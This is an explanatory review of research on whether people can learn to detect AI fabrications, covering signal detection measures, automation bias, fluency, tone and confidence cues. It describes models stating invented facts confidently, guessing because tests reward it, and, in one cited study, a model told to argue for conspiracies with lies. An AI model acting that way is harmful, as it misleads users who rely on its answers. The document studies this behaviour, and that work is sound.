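# Can people be trained to catch AI fabrications, and does the skill transfer?

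## What catching a fabrication means and how it is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It can answer questions on almost any subject, but some of its answers are false, and these are written as fluently and confidently as the true ones. Many safeguards depend on a person reading the answer and noticing the error. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test whether people can learn to notice such errors, and whether training on one set of errors helps them catch others.

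*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) used questions about minor visual details in films, because little text online mentions such details. One question was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The correct answer is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo, but a model called Step 3.5 Flash gave different answers on different occasions: a 2007 Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo Giulia Quadrifoglio, and a 1960 Fiat 600 Multipla. It described the Fiat 500 as "a notable part of her character's practical and resourceful nature".

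The tone of these answers doesn't reveal that they are false. A reader who remembers the film would catch all of them. A reader who knows only the cast could catch the Alfa Romeo, because that answer puts Monica Bellucci in a role that Paola Cortellesi plays. A reader who knows neither could ask again, get a different car, and conclude that at least one answer was wrong, but not which. To find the right car, that reader would have to look it up, even if the answer cited a source. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the reply cited the Internet Movie Car Database for a 2016 Toyota Auris.

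A fabrication is a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. Most researchers call it a hallucination, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for plausible falsehoods. Neither word should suggest lying. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) distinguishes these errors from human misinformation because the system does not intend to deceive and is not aware of being wrong.

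Kalai and colleagues trace fabrications to how developers train and grade models. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but most standard tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing. When asked three times for Kalai's own birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates.

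### Errors of fact and errors of faithfulness

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a test of question answering in Arabic, distinguishes factual hallucinations, which contradict verifiable knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which the supplied text does not support even if they happen to be true. Suppose a manager asks a model to summarize a company's annual report, and the summary includes the correct number of staff. If the report never mentions that number, it is a faithfulness hallucination.

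A summary can also repeat its source accurately and still be false. Shao describes a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated summary at the top of search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Comparing the summary with its source would expose the staff number but not the claim about bees. To catch that, a reader has to know something about computers or recognise satire.

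People can catch some errors without outside knowledge. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, which anyone can catch by counting. A high catch rate on errors like this would be poor evidence that the same people could catch an invented car.

Answers also tend to mix correct and false claims. The *HalluScore* annotators used a separate label for answers that got the main question right but added invented facts. When Marcoccia and colleagues scored what people wrote about Monica's vehicle, they accepted "a Toyota" and even "a car". So any figure for how many errors people catch depends on an answer key and on how wrong someone decides an answer must be to count as false.

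Catching a fabrication also differs from recognising that a machine wrote the text. Chatbot users already know that a machine wrote it, and recognising machine prose wouldn't help them tell a model's true sentences from its false ones, because the model wrote both. The two skills are easy to confuse in the literature because researchers measure them with the same statistics. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), for example, people judged whether GPT-4 or a human had written a reply and did well above chance, but this doesn't show whether they could tell true replies from false ones.

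### Separating skill from suspicion

In the usual experiment, people receive a batch of AI answers, some of them false, and accept or reject each one. The catch rate is the share of false answers that a person rejects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the person wrongly rejects. Combining the two into accuracy, the share of all answers that the person judged correctly, can easily mislead.

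Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of how well people catch fabrications. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it is 90% accurate, while someone who reads carefully, catches 60 of the false answers and wrongly rejects a fifth of the good ones is only 78% accurate. The catch rate, the share of false answers a person rejects, is also misleading on its own, since anybody can reach 100% by rejecting everything. For the same reason, a test made up entirely of false answers cannot measure this skill. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used advice that was almost always wrong. That suited their question about how the mere availability of an answer affects people, but someone who distrusted all the advice would have appeared discerning.

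Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, a set of methods for any task in which a person has to tell two kinds of thing apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the arithmetic, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who must catch an AI system's errors. The idea is that every answer arouses some amount of doubt in the reader. False answers arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so the doubts form two overlapping bell curves, one for true answers and one for false. The reader picks a cut-off and rejects whatever falls above it. How far apart the curves lie is a matter of skill, or discrimination. Where the reader puts the cut-off is a matter of general suspicion, or response bias. Two formulas recover them from the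 two rates:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, and about −1 for 16%. A d' of 0 means the reader cannot tell false answers from true ones, and a larger d' means the reader distinguishes them better. A negative c means the reader tends to call answers false, and a positive c means the reader tends to accept them as true. In *Beyond pass or fail*, people sorting GPT-4's replies from human ones reached a d' of 1.36 in one task and 1.10 in the other.

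Now suppose the careful reader sees a warning that AI answers are often wrong, then judges another 1,000 answers of the same kind.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False answers caught, of 100 | 60 | 75 |
| True answers wrongly rejected, of 900 | 180 | 306 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 67% |
| d' | about 1.1 | about 1.1 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.13 |

Before the warning, d' is z(60%) − z(20%) = 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. After the warning, it is z(75%) − z(34%) = 0.67 − (−0.41), which is also about 1.1. The reader became more suspicious of true and false answers alike, but no better at telling them apart. A study that reported only the catch rate would show an improvement of a quarter, while one that reported only accuracy would show a decline. If the reader had learned something about what false answers look like, and caught 75% of them while still rejecting only 20% of the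 true ones, d' would have risen to about 1.5.

More suspicion can still be worthwhile. The warning in this example led to 15 extra catches and 126 extra false alarms, a little over eight false alarms for each catch. That trade is worth making if a false alarm takes two minutes to check and a miss puts a nonexistent case in a court filing. It probably isn't for somebody settling an argument about a film. But reporting the extra catches as skill is misleading, because a person who has merely become warier will keep rejecting more correct answers in order to catch more fabrications.

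Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured a shift of this kind in *Beyond Accuracy*, though in AI judges rather than people. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of them correct and half containing a planted error. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks that the recommending assistant had supposedly made. The judges' accuracy was 80% without this account and 70% with it. They caught practically every error in both conditions, but with the account their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, c moved from −0.94 to −1.59 and d' rose from 2.4 to 2.7. Their accuracy fell because they had become more inclined to report errors, not because they had become worse at detecting them.

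That d' needs a little caution because the z of 100% is infinite, so researchers move perfect scores slightly inwards before calculating it. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people guessing which of their teammates were AI, uses the common method, which adds half a catch to the number caught and one to the number of answers. A reader who catches 10 out of 10 then counts as catching about 95%. When catch rates are as close to 100% as those Chen and colleagues found, small adjustments change d' considerably, so it is safer to conclude that discrimination did not fall than that it improved.

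### Reliance, trust and knowing which answers are wrong

Much of the research on people and AI uses different terms for the same two mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling about the system, and give the example of lawyers who filed a brief citing six invented court decisions. One common explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. Under-reliance gets less attention, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that it can do as much harm.

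Counting only one of the two mistakes, accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones, can give a badly misleading picture of how well people do. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When people's first judgement disagreed with the AI's, they kept it 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time if the AI was right. Together, those rates give a d' of only about 0.4, so the 80% mostly reflects people sticking with what they already thought. The figures cover only disagreements, and the AI systems gave verdicts on cases rather than written answers to questions, so they don't show how a reader with no prior opinion would judge a written answer.

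It helps to know what a person thought before seeing the AI's answer, because someone who gives the same wrong answer may have followed the AI or may have believed it all along. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which took people through the decision in steps. This lets researchers compare each person's answers before and after the advice.

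Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression of a system, whereas relying on the system well requires telling its good advice from its bad, case by case. Researchers often ask whether trust is calibrated, which *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) explains as a match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy it actually is. Calibrated trust is not enough to catch fabrications. Suppose a reader knows that exactly 10% of a model's answers are false, but not which ones. If the reader rejects 100 answers at random from a batch of 1,000, they will on average catch 10 false answers and raise 90 false alarms. Their trust is perfectly calibrated, but their d' is 0 because they cannot tell false answers from true ones.

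Knowing the overall error rate does help a reader decide whether to use a system for a given job and how much of its output to check. The two kinds of knowledge can also be hard to separate. A reader who learns that a model gets capital cities right but invents the details of obscure films will do better on a test that mixes the two by doubting every answer about films, but may be guessing as much as before about which film answers are true. A training course that teaches people where a model is weak could therefore raise d' on a mixed test without making anyone better at telling true answers from false ones on the same subject.

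Near transfer means using a trained skill on tasks much like those in the training. It occurs if practice at catching invented details about some films helps a person catch invented details about other films. Far transfer means using the skill on tasks that differ from the training in subject, kind of error, AI system or time. It occurs if, a year later, the same practice helps that person catch a newer model's false claim about a drug.

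## How people judge an AI answer without checking it

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise his own study of poetry workshops about environmental change. According to the summary, the study proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth recognised the error because he had written the paper, but he thinks he could not have spotted it from the summary alone if the paper had been someone else's.

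Most readers are in that second position, and many of them don't look anything up. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. These readers have to judge an answer by what they already know and by whether it seems plausible, contradicts itself, reads well and sounds confident.

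A cue like this helps only if it is more common in false answers than in true ones, or the reverse. Some cues of style meet this test in older sources. For example, a letter supposedly from a bank is probably fake if it is full of spelling mistakes. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. One reason is that a model writes true and false sentences in the same style, so much of what readers learned from judging human writers no longer applies.

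### What the reader already knows

Knowledge is the best of these cues because it bears on the claim itself rather than how it is worded. But the reader has to know the specific fact in question. Someone can know a great deal about environmental communication without knowing what Illingworth and his co-author found in 2018.

In 2026, researchers at Radboud University gave conversations about *The Lord of the Rings* to readers who had passed a quiz on the subject. Some conversations were fluent and others curt, and some of each kind contained fabrications. Most of the readers missed the fabrications.

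One explanation is that the fans didn't know the particular facts that were wrong, since nobody knows everything about Middle-earth and a quiz covers only a little of it. Another is that they knew the facts but failed to use them, which psychologists have known for decades can happen. Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Moses fits the question well enough for a reader to carry on without checking the name against memory.

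Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, largely ruled out the first explanation by giving everyone the relevant knowledge moments before the test. They showed 27 people, mostly students, a picture for six seconds and then a one-sentence description of it, one word at a time. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can process images, wrote the descriptions. Each of the 60 pictures had one true description and one with a false detail, such as the wrong object or the wrong number of things. After each sentence, people judged whether it matched the picture.

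Participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They caught between 86% and 91% of the false ones, depending on the kind of error, which implies that they accepted only about 80% of the true ones. Those rates give a d' of roughly 2, meaning that they were good at telling true sentences from false ones. They still missed about one false sentence in eight, even though, unlike someone skimming a chatbot's answer at work, they were looking for errors and had seen the evidence a few seconds earlier.

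Throughout the task, Zhu and colleagues recorded participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Averaging the recordings over many words shows how the brain typically responds in the first second after a word appears. Researchers associate the earliest parts of that response with attention, a part around 400 milliseconds with fitting the word's meaning into its context, and a part around 600 milliseconds with going back over something that didn't fit.

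When people caught a false word, their responses were larger than for true words at all of these stages. When they missed one, their responses did not differ significantly from those to true words at any stage. Zhu and colleagues also trained programs to pick out the false words from the recordings alone. Given one false and one true word, the best program ranked them correctly 94% of the time if the person had caught the false word, and 53% of the time, close to chance, if the person had missed it.

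The experiment can't establish whether a missed fabrication leaves a trace in the brain. Each person missed only about seven false sentences, so the averages for missed words are noisy, and the study was large enough to rule out only medium or large differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers may register some conflict without becoming aware of it, because at around 400 milliseconds the responses to missed words did not differ significantly from those to caught words either.

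If readers faintly sense that something is off in an AI answer but ignore it, a course could teach them to stop and attend to it. If they sense nothing, advice to trust their instincts would not help, and they would need either more knowledge or a habit of checking answers that seem fine.

### Plausibility and contradictions

A reader who doesn't know a fact can still use general knowledge to judge whether a claim about it is plausible. This works well on gross errors. For example, few people need to look anything up to doubt that microscopic bees power computers.

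*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments on how the size of an error affects people's judgment of an AI answer. In it, 419 people recruited online saw questions with genuine, slightly false or grossly false answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They rated how accurate the answers seemed and could like, dislike or share them, as on social media. On average, they rated the genuine answers most accurate and the grossly false ones least accurate, with the slightly false ones in between. Their likes, dislikes and shares followed the same pattern.

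Readers' judgements tracked the truth to some extent, and more closely for large errors than for small ones, probably because a grossly false answer conflicts with more of what a reader knows. The results are therefore more reassuring about absurd answers than about a wrong date or dosage in an otherwise correct one. Average ratings also don't show how many readers caught the errors, because a group can rate false answers lower than true ones while many of its members still believe them. And since the researchers controlled how false each version was, the results don't show how often people notice the errors that models make in ordinary use.

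Some participants also saw a warning that answers might be inaccurate. They rated the false answers as less accurate than people who saw no warning did, but their ratings of genuine answers were not significantly different. General suspicion would have lowered both ratings, so the wider gap suggests that the warning helped them tell false answers from genuine ones. A warning can't supply missing facts, but it might prompt people to use facts they already have, which readers of the Moses question failed to do.

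Still, the false alarm rate could have risen slightly even if it "did not change significantly", and where most answers are true, even a small rise can add more false alarms than catches.

Judging an answer by its plausibility can fail because a language model writes what is likely to come next, so what it invents tends to be plausible too. For example, the heroine of one Italian comedy drives a Toyota Aygo, but a Fiat 500 is probably more plausible, so a reader choosing between them on that basis would pick the fabricated Fiat. Precise details can mislead in a similar way. Illingworth remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked, though a model can write "27%" as easily as "somewhat".

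Readers may also mistake an argument with plenty of supporting detail for a sound one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It raised belief when it argued for the theory and lowered belief when it argued against it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and afterwards reported greater trust in AI.

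This was deliberate deception about contested subjects, and the researchers measured beliefs, not catch rates, so the results are weak evidence of how often people miss an accidental error. When Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became much less able to promote conspiracies. That suggests that much of its persuasiveness had come from false or misleading claims, and that many people had not recognized them. Still, arguing against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief than arguing for one. It also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that people wrote afterwards, while arguing for a conspiracy had little.

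Contradictions are more dependable evidence of an error. If an answer gives a company's founding date as 1987 in one paragraph and 1991 in another, the reader can tell without outside knowledge that at least one date is wrong. The same goes for a model that names a different car each time someone asks. But a consistent answer can still be false. The invented 27% contradicted nothing else in its summary, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Finding a contradiction also takes effort, because the reader has to remember the first date on reaching the second. Checking for contradictions is likely to work best on long answers with many facts that constrain each other, and to be nearly useless on a single sentence.

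### Fluency and tone

Fluency is how smooth, well-formed and easy to read a text is. People tend to believe things that are easy to read, even when the ease has nothing to do with the content. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out from the background and others in colours that were hard to make out. People were more likely to call a statement true when it was easy to read.

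Ryser and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that people trust fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not they are correct. They also report that references, even invented ones, increase trust until somebody looks them up. Trusting clear writing is understandable, because a person who writes clearly about tax law has often studied it, and someone making things up may hesitate or become vague. But language models write well even about things on which they have no information.

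In signal detection terms, fluency that is equal in true and false answers changes readers' response bias but not their discrimination. Readers become a little more willing to accept any answer, so they catch a smaller share of false answers and wrongly reject a smaller share of true ones. A reader who has mostly seen correct answers may never notice the change.

Tone seems to matter too, though experiments don't agree on how. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar explain that people ordinarily have a low opinion of machines' intuition and judgement, and that a conversational manner weakens this prejudice, which was useful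 here because the information was wrong.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, that people using a chatbot to help with a difficult quiz were less susceptible to its fabrications when it was polite. This result and the one on chattiness can both be right, since a chatbot can be polite without being chatty, and the tasks differed. Together they make it hard to say that a friendly manner in general makes people credulous. Neither gives readers a reason to judge an answer's accuracy by its tone, because a developer can make a chatbot warmer or more brusque without changing how often it is wrong.

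### How sure the answer sounds

Expressions of doubt ought to be more useful. When a doctor says "I'm fairly sure, but let me check", a sensible patient treats the statement differently from one made without hesitation. This works with a language model only if the model has some information about how likely it is to be right and its words convey that information.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and his colleagues measured both a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. They estimated the model's confidence from its internal probabilities, for example how strongly it favoured option A over the other options in a multiple-choice question. They then showed people the model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), reported that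 301 people each received 40 questions, ranging from high school to professional level, across the sciences and humanities.

The researchers compared the two kinds of confidence using expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by how confident someone is in them, then compares that confidence with the share of answers in each group that are correct. If a reader is 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% of them are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. The overall figure is the average across all groups, with larger groups counting for more.

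Readers, judging from the text, often expressed high confidence in answers that were much less accurate than they believed. The models' internal confidence was also too high on the multiple-choice questions, but it matched the accuracy of the answers much better than the readers' confidence did. Steyvers calls this difference the calibration gap. He also describes a discrimination gap, a difference in how well people and models distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

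In a second experiment, the researchers changed the wording of the answers to match the model's internal confidence. An answer might begin "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers adjusted their confidence accordingly, and both their calibration and their discrimination improved. They did this without training, because the wording indicated how likely an answer was to be correct.

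Longer explanations also made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. So readers respond to cues in the text, but they are not good at telling which ones indicate reliability.

Unfortunately, the wording that helped them came from the researchers, and a model's description of its own confidence is much less informative. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports an experiment in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at answering trivia questions, making predictions about American football and the Academy Awards, and identifying drawings in a game. Both the people and the models tended to overestimate themselves.

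Models may represent their chances of being right better than they express them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers put the same questions to a model many times and recorded how often it was right. A simple statistical method could predict that success rate from the model's internal activity, even when nobody had asked the model about its confidence. But the pattern of activity linked to being right was almost unrelated to the pattern linked to expressing confidence. A reader who sees "I'm certain" therefore gets little of the model's information about whether the answer is right. Careful reading can't recover information that isn't in the text, but developers may be able to fix this, and the paper proposes a method that narrows the gap.

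### What people say they notice

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% said they had come across one. Of those who said they had come across one, 58% said they had recognised it mainly by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One person said the answers "contradicted common sense", and another said they were "inconsistent or simply wrong".

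These reports need careful reading because people can describe only the errors they noticed. Someone who catches the badly written fabrications and misses the well-written ones will think that poor writing is the sign of a fabrication, and every error they remember will support that belief. One respondent, who was unsure whether they had ever encountered a fabrication, said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18% who said they had never come across a hallucination may have been lucky, used the models for tasks that involve few facts, or missed every hallucination they saw.

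Encountering errors did not always make people more cautious. Among respondents, 49% said their trust had not changed, while 31% described a significant loss of trust. Some relied on a chatbot for everyday questions but not for important ones.

Knowing that models make mistakes is not enough to change what people do. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students on a summer course in 2025. Before a lesson on the subject, the students answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on a recent tour, and looked for ten links to support one side of a debate. Language models without web access do badly at both tasks, because their training text ends before recent events and they can produce convincing links to pages that don't exist. All the students said they understood well that models can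 be inaccurate. But they could not explain in any depth how or why the errors occur, and what they knew did not correspond to whether they chose a suitable tool or checked its answers.

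## Automation bias: how AI advice changes a checker's judgement

People who know that language models make mistakes may still fail to check an answer, partly because seeing it changes how they look for evidence.

Suppose an editor has to give the year in which a bridge opened. Without an AI draft, she searches for the bridge, learns that construction began in 1928 and that traffic first crossed in 1932, and gives 1932. Now suppose she starts from an AI draft that says 1928. Psychologists have found that people usually adjust too little from the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring, and 1928 is now her first answer. She also gathers less information, because she searches for the bridge and "1928" together, finds a page that contains both, and stops before reaching the other date. The sentence now looks settled, so she turns to the four other articles on her desk. She may also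 feel only partly responsible for the date, since the software company presumably tested its product and a colleague will read the page after her.

She has checked the date, in a sense, but the draft determined what she searched for and when she stopped. This is automation bias.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI advice in hiring, quotes a definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, as the editor does if she prints 1928. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. She would make one if she checked only the claims that a program had highlighted as doubtful and missed a false one it had not highlighted. A chatbot's summary of a contract can cause either mistake. The reader may make a commission error if the summary misstates the notice period, and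 an omission error if it leaves out a penalty clause. Tests in which people mark AI statements as true or false measure only commission errors, because people cannot mark a clause that is missing.

### Autopilots and control rooms

Concern about these errors began with automated aircraft and industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process industries, with examples from the flight deck. Designers in these fields expected a human operator to take over in abnormal conditions. She described the irony that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial. The system handles the routine work, and the operator has to deal with the rest after a long spell of watching.

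People are bad at monitoring reliable machines. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) gives the example of a China Airlines crew who failed to monitor engine thrust before their aircraft went into a barrel roll. Researchers use the term "complacency" for this failure to monitor an otherwise reliable system, and for years they studied it separately from automation bias.

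Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of studies and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. Complacency appears when a person has several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They concluded that automation bias involves similar processes, so it is more than a mistaken opinion about the machine. How badly people do depends on the person, the situation and the system together. If this is right, the editor's four other articles could matter as much as what she thinks of AI.

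They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects experts, that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. Adding a second reader is therefore not a sure solution.

The review's conclusion doesn't settle whether people can learn to catch fabrications, because a treatment can fail to prevent errors and still make them rarer. The review also covers only what researchers had tried by 2010, with automated aids that did not converse, and telling operators to be careful is a much weaker treatment than, for example, letting the automation fail during practice. Accountability also seems to help. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people made fewer commission errors when they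 were held accountable for accuracy. This is also some evidence that a feeling of shared responsibility contributes to the problem.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two ways an automated aid can fail, by giving wrong advice or by giving none. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control process, some with help from an aid that was correct for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. While it worked, people were faster and more accurate and had a lower workload. They became slower and somewhat less accurate when it disappeared, but their accuracy fell much more when it was wrong.

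A fabrication resembles a wrong diagnosis, while an "I don't know" reply resembles a missing diagnosis. If the result carries over, training a model to decline questions it cannot answer would replace a more harmful failure with a less harmful one, even if the model answered no more questions correctly. Wickens and colleagues made a similar recommendation, that an aid should indicate when its confidence is low. However, they tested only the aid's first failure, which according to Wickens people handle particularly badly because they don't expect it.

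The effect of automation also depends on how much of the job it does. Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, which people steered by hand, with the help of a guidance line, or by autopilot. After six correct runs, the system received the wrong coordinates and guided the arm into a table. People using the autopilot had performed best until then, but they performed worst on that run. The guidance line had also improved on manual control, and it reduced performance only slightly when it was wrong. A chatbot that writes a finished answer is closer to the autopilot, while a search tool that displays relevant passages is closer to the guidance line.

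### When the advice comes from a language model

Across five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions about films, including one about *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could decline to answer any question. Some had access to a language model's advice, which was almost always wrong.

In the experiments that measured accuracy, people who were not paid for correct answers got 27.5% right without the AI and 9.2% with its bad advice. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, averaging 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

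The AI's advice led people to give up correct answers as well as to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. In the third of the four numbered studies, unpaid participants without the AI declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and, by subtraction, got 40% wrong. Those with the AI declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. If the advice had only replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer, the share of correct answers would have stayed at 28%. Participants were assigned to the two groups at random, so many of those with the AI must have given up a correct answer that they knew or could have guessed.

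The advice affected participants even when they hadn't asked for it. In the final experiment, it appeared automatically beside each question, as a search engine's AI summary does, and the share of questions that unpaid participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In the third study, this reduced how often people asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six, and raised their accuracy with the AI from 11% to 16%. They still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% among paid participants without the AI. By these figures, people with the AI lost about 6 cents a question on average and people without it lost about half a cent, so both groups would have done better financially by declining every question.

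In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

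In the first experiment, people without the AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on a little over half the puzzles, and followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Those rates give a d' of only about 0.6. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

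Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. It was more common among people who trusted AI more and less common among those who did better on a short reasoning test. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

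In the third experiment, some participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the AI, they were much better at rejecting its mistakes.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct advice rejected | 12.4% | 7.8% |
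| d' | about 0.3 | about 1.2 |
| c | 1.0 | 0.8 |

They also rejected less of the correct advice, so they had not just become warier. This is encouraging because it suggests that automation bias can be reduced.

It's less clear that they learned anything about spotting AI errors. Everyone also did one puzzle without the AI, and 64% of those given payment and feedback solved it, compared with 42% of the others. They were probably working harder on every puzzle and rejecting the AI's answer when it differed from their own. This works when people can calculate the answer, such as the price of a ball, but someone who hasn't seen an Italian film can't work out the make of a car in it, however hard they try. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, or show whether the improvement would last without them. Even with both, people followed more than half of the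 wrong advice.

### Bias or reasonable trust

A person can follow wrong advice without being careless. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on a type of question, and a reader working alone would be right 60% of the time. If the reader can't tell which answers are wrong and checking takes a lot of effort, they do best to accept every answer. An experimenter who looked only at the wrong answers would see the reader accept all of them, and could wrongly conclude that the reader believes everything a machine says.

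Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out this defence, because following advice that is nearly always wrong cannot be sensible delegation. They judge the trust by how the advice turned out, but whether trust is reasonable depends on what a person could have known at the time. The participants didn't know which model they were using and had little way of discovering how bad it was on these questions. When the researchers put the same six questions to three leading models, the models were often right on all but the one about Monica's car, so somebody used to such models had good grounds for expecting a correct answer. The experiments show that AI advice displaces what people know, but not that deferring to it was unreasonable.

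The older experiments have the same weakness, since people have good reason to rely on an aid after several perfect trials in a row. Shaw told PsyPost that cognitive surrender doesn't mean that using AI is irrational, and his data support this. In his first experiment, people with an AI that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that an aid may do more harm than good if its reliability is below about 70–75%, but the threshold must depend on how well people would do alone, and Shaw's puzzles were hard.

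People do not always rely too much on automated advice. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), members of the public and West Point cadets identified aircraft using a guide and automated advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. That difference partly reflects how often the advice was right, because more correct advice gives people more chances to reject it. Still, people who can compare the advice with something else may be harder to mislead than people who have only the advice.

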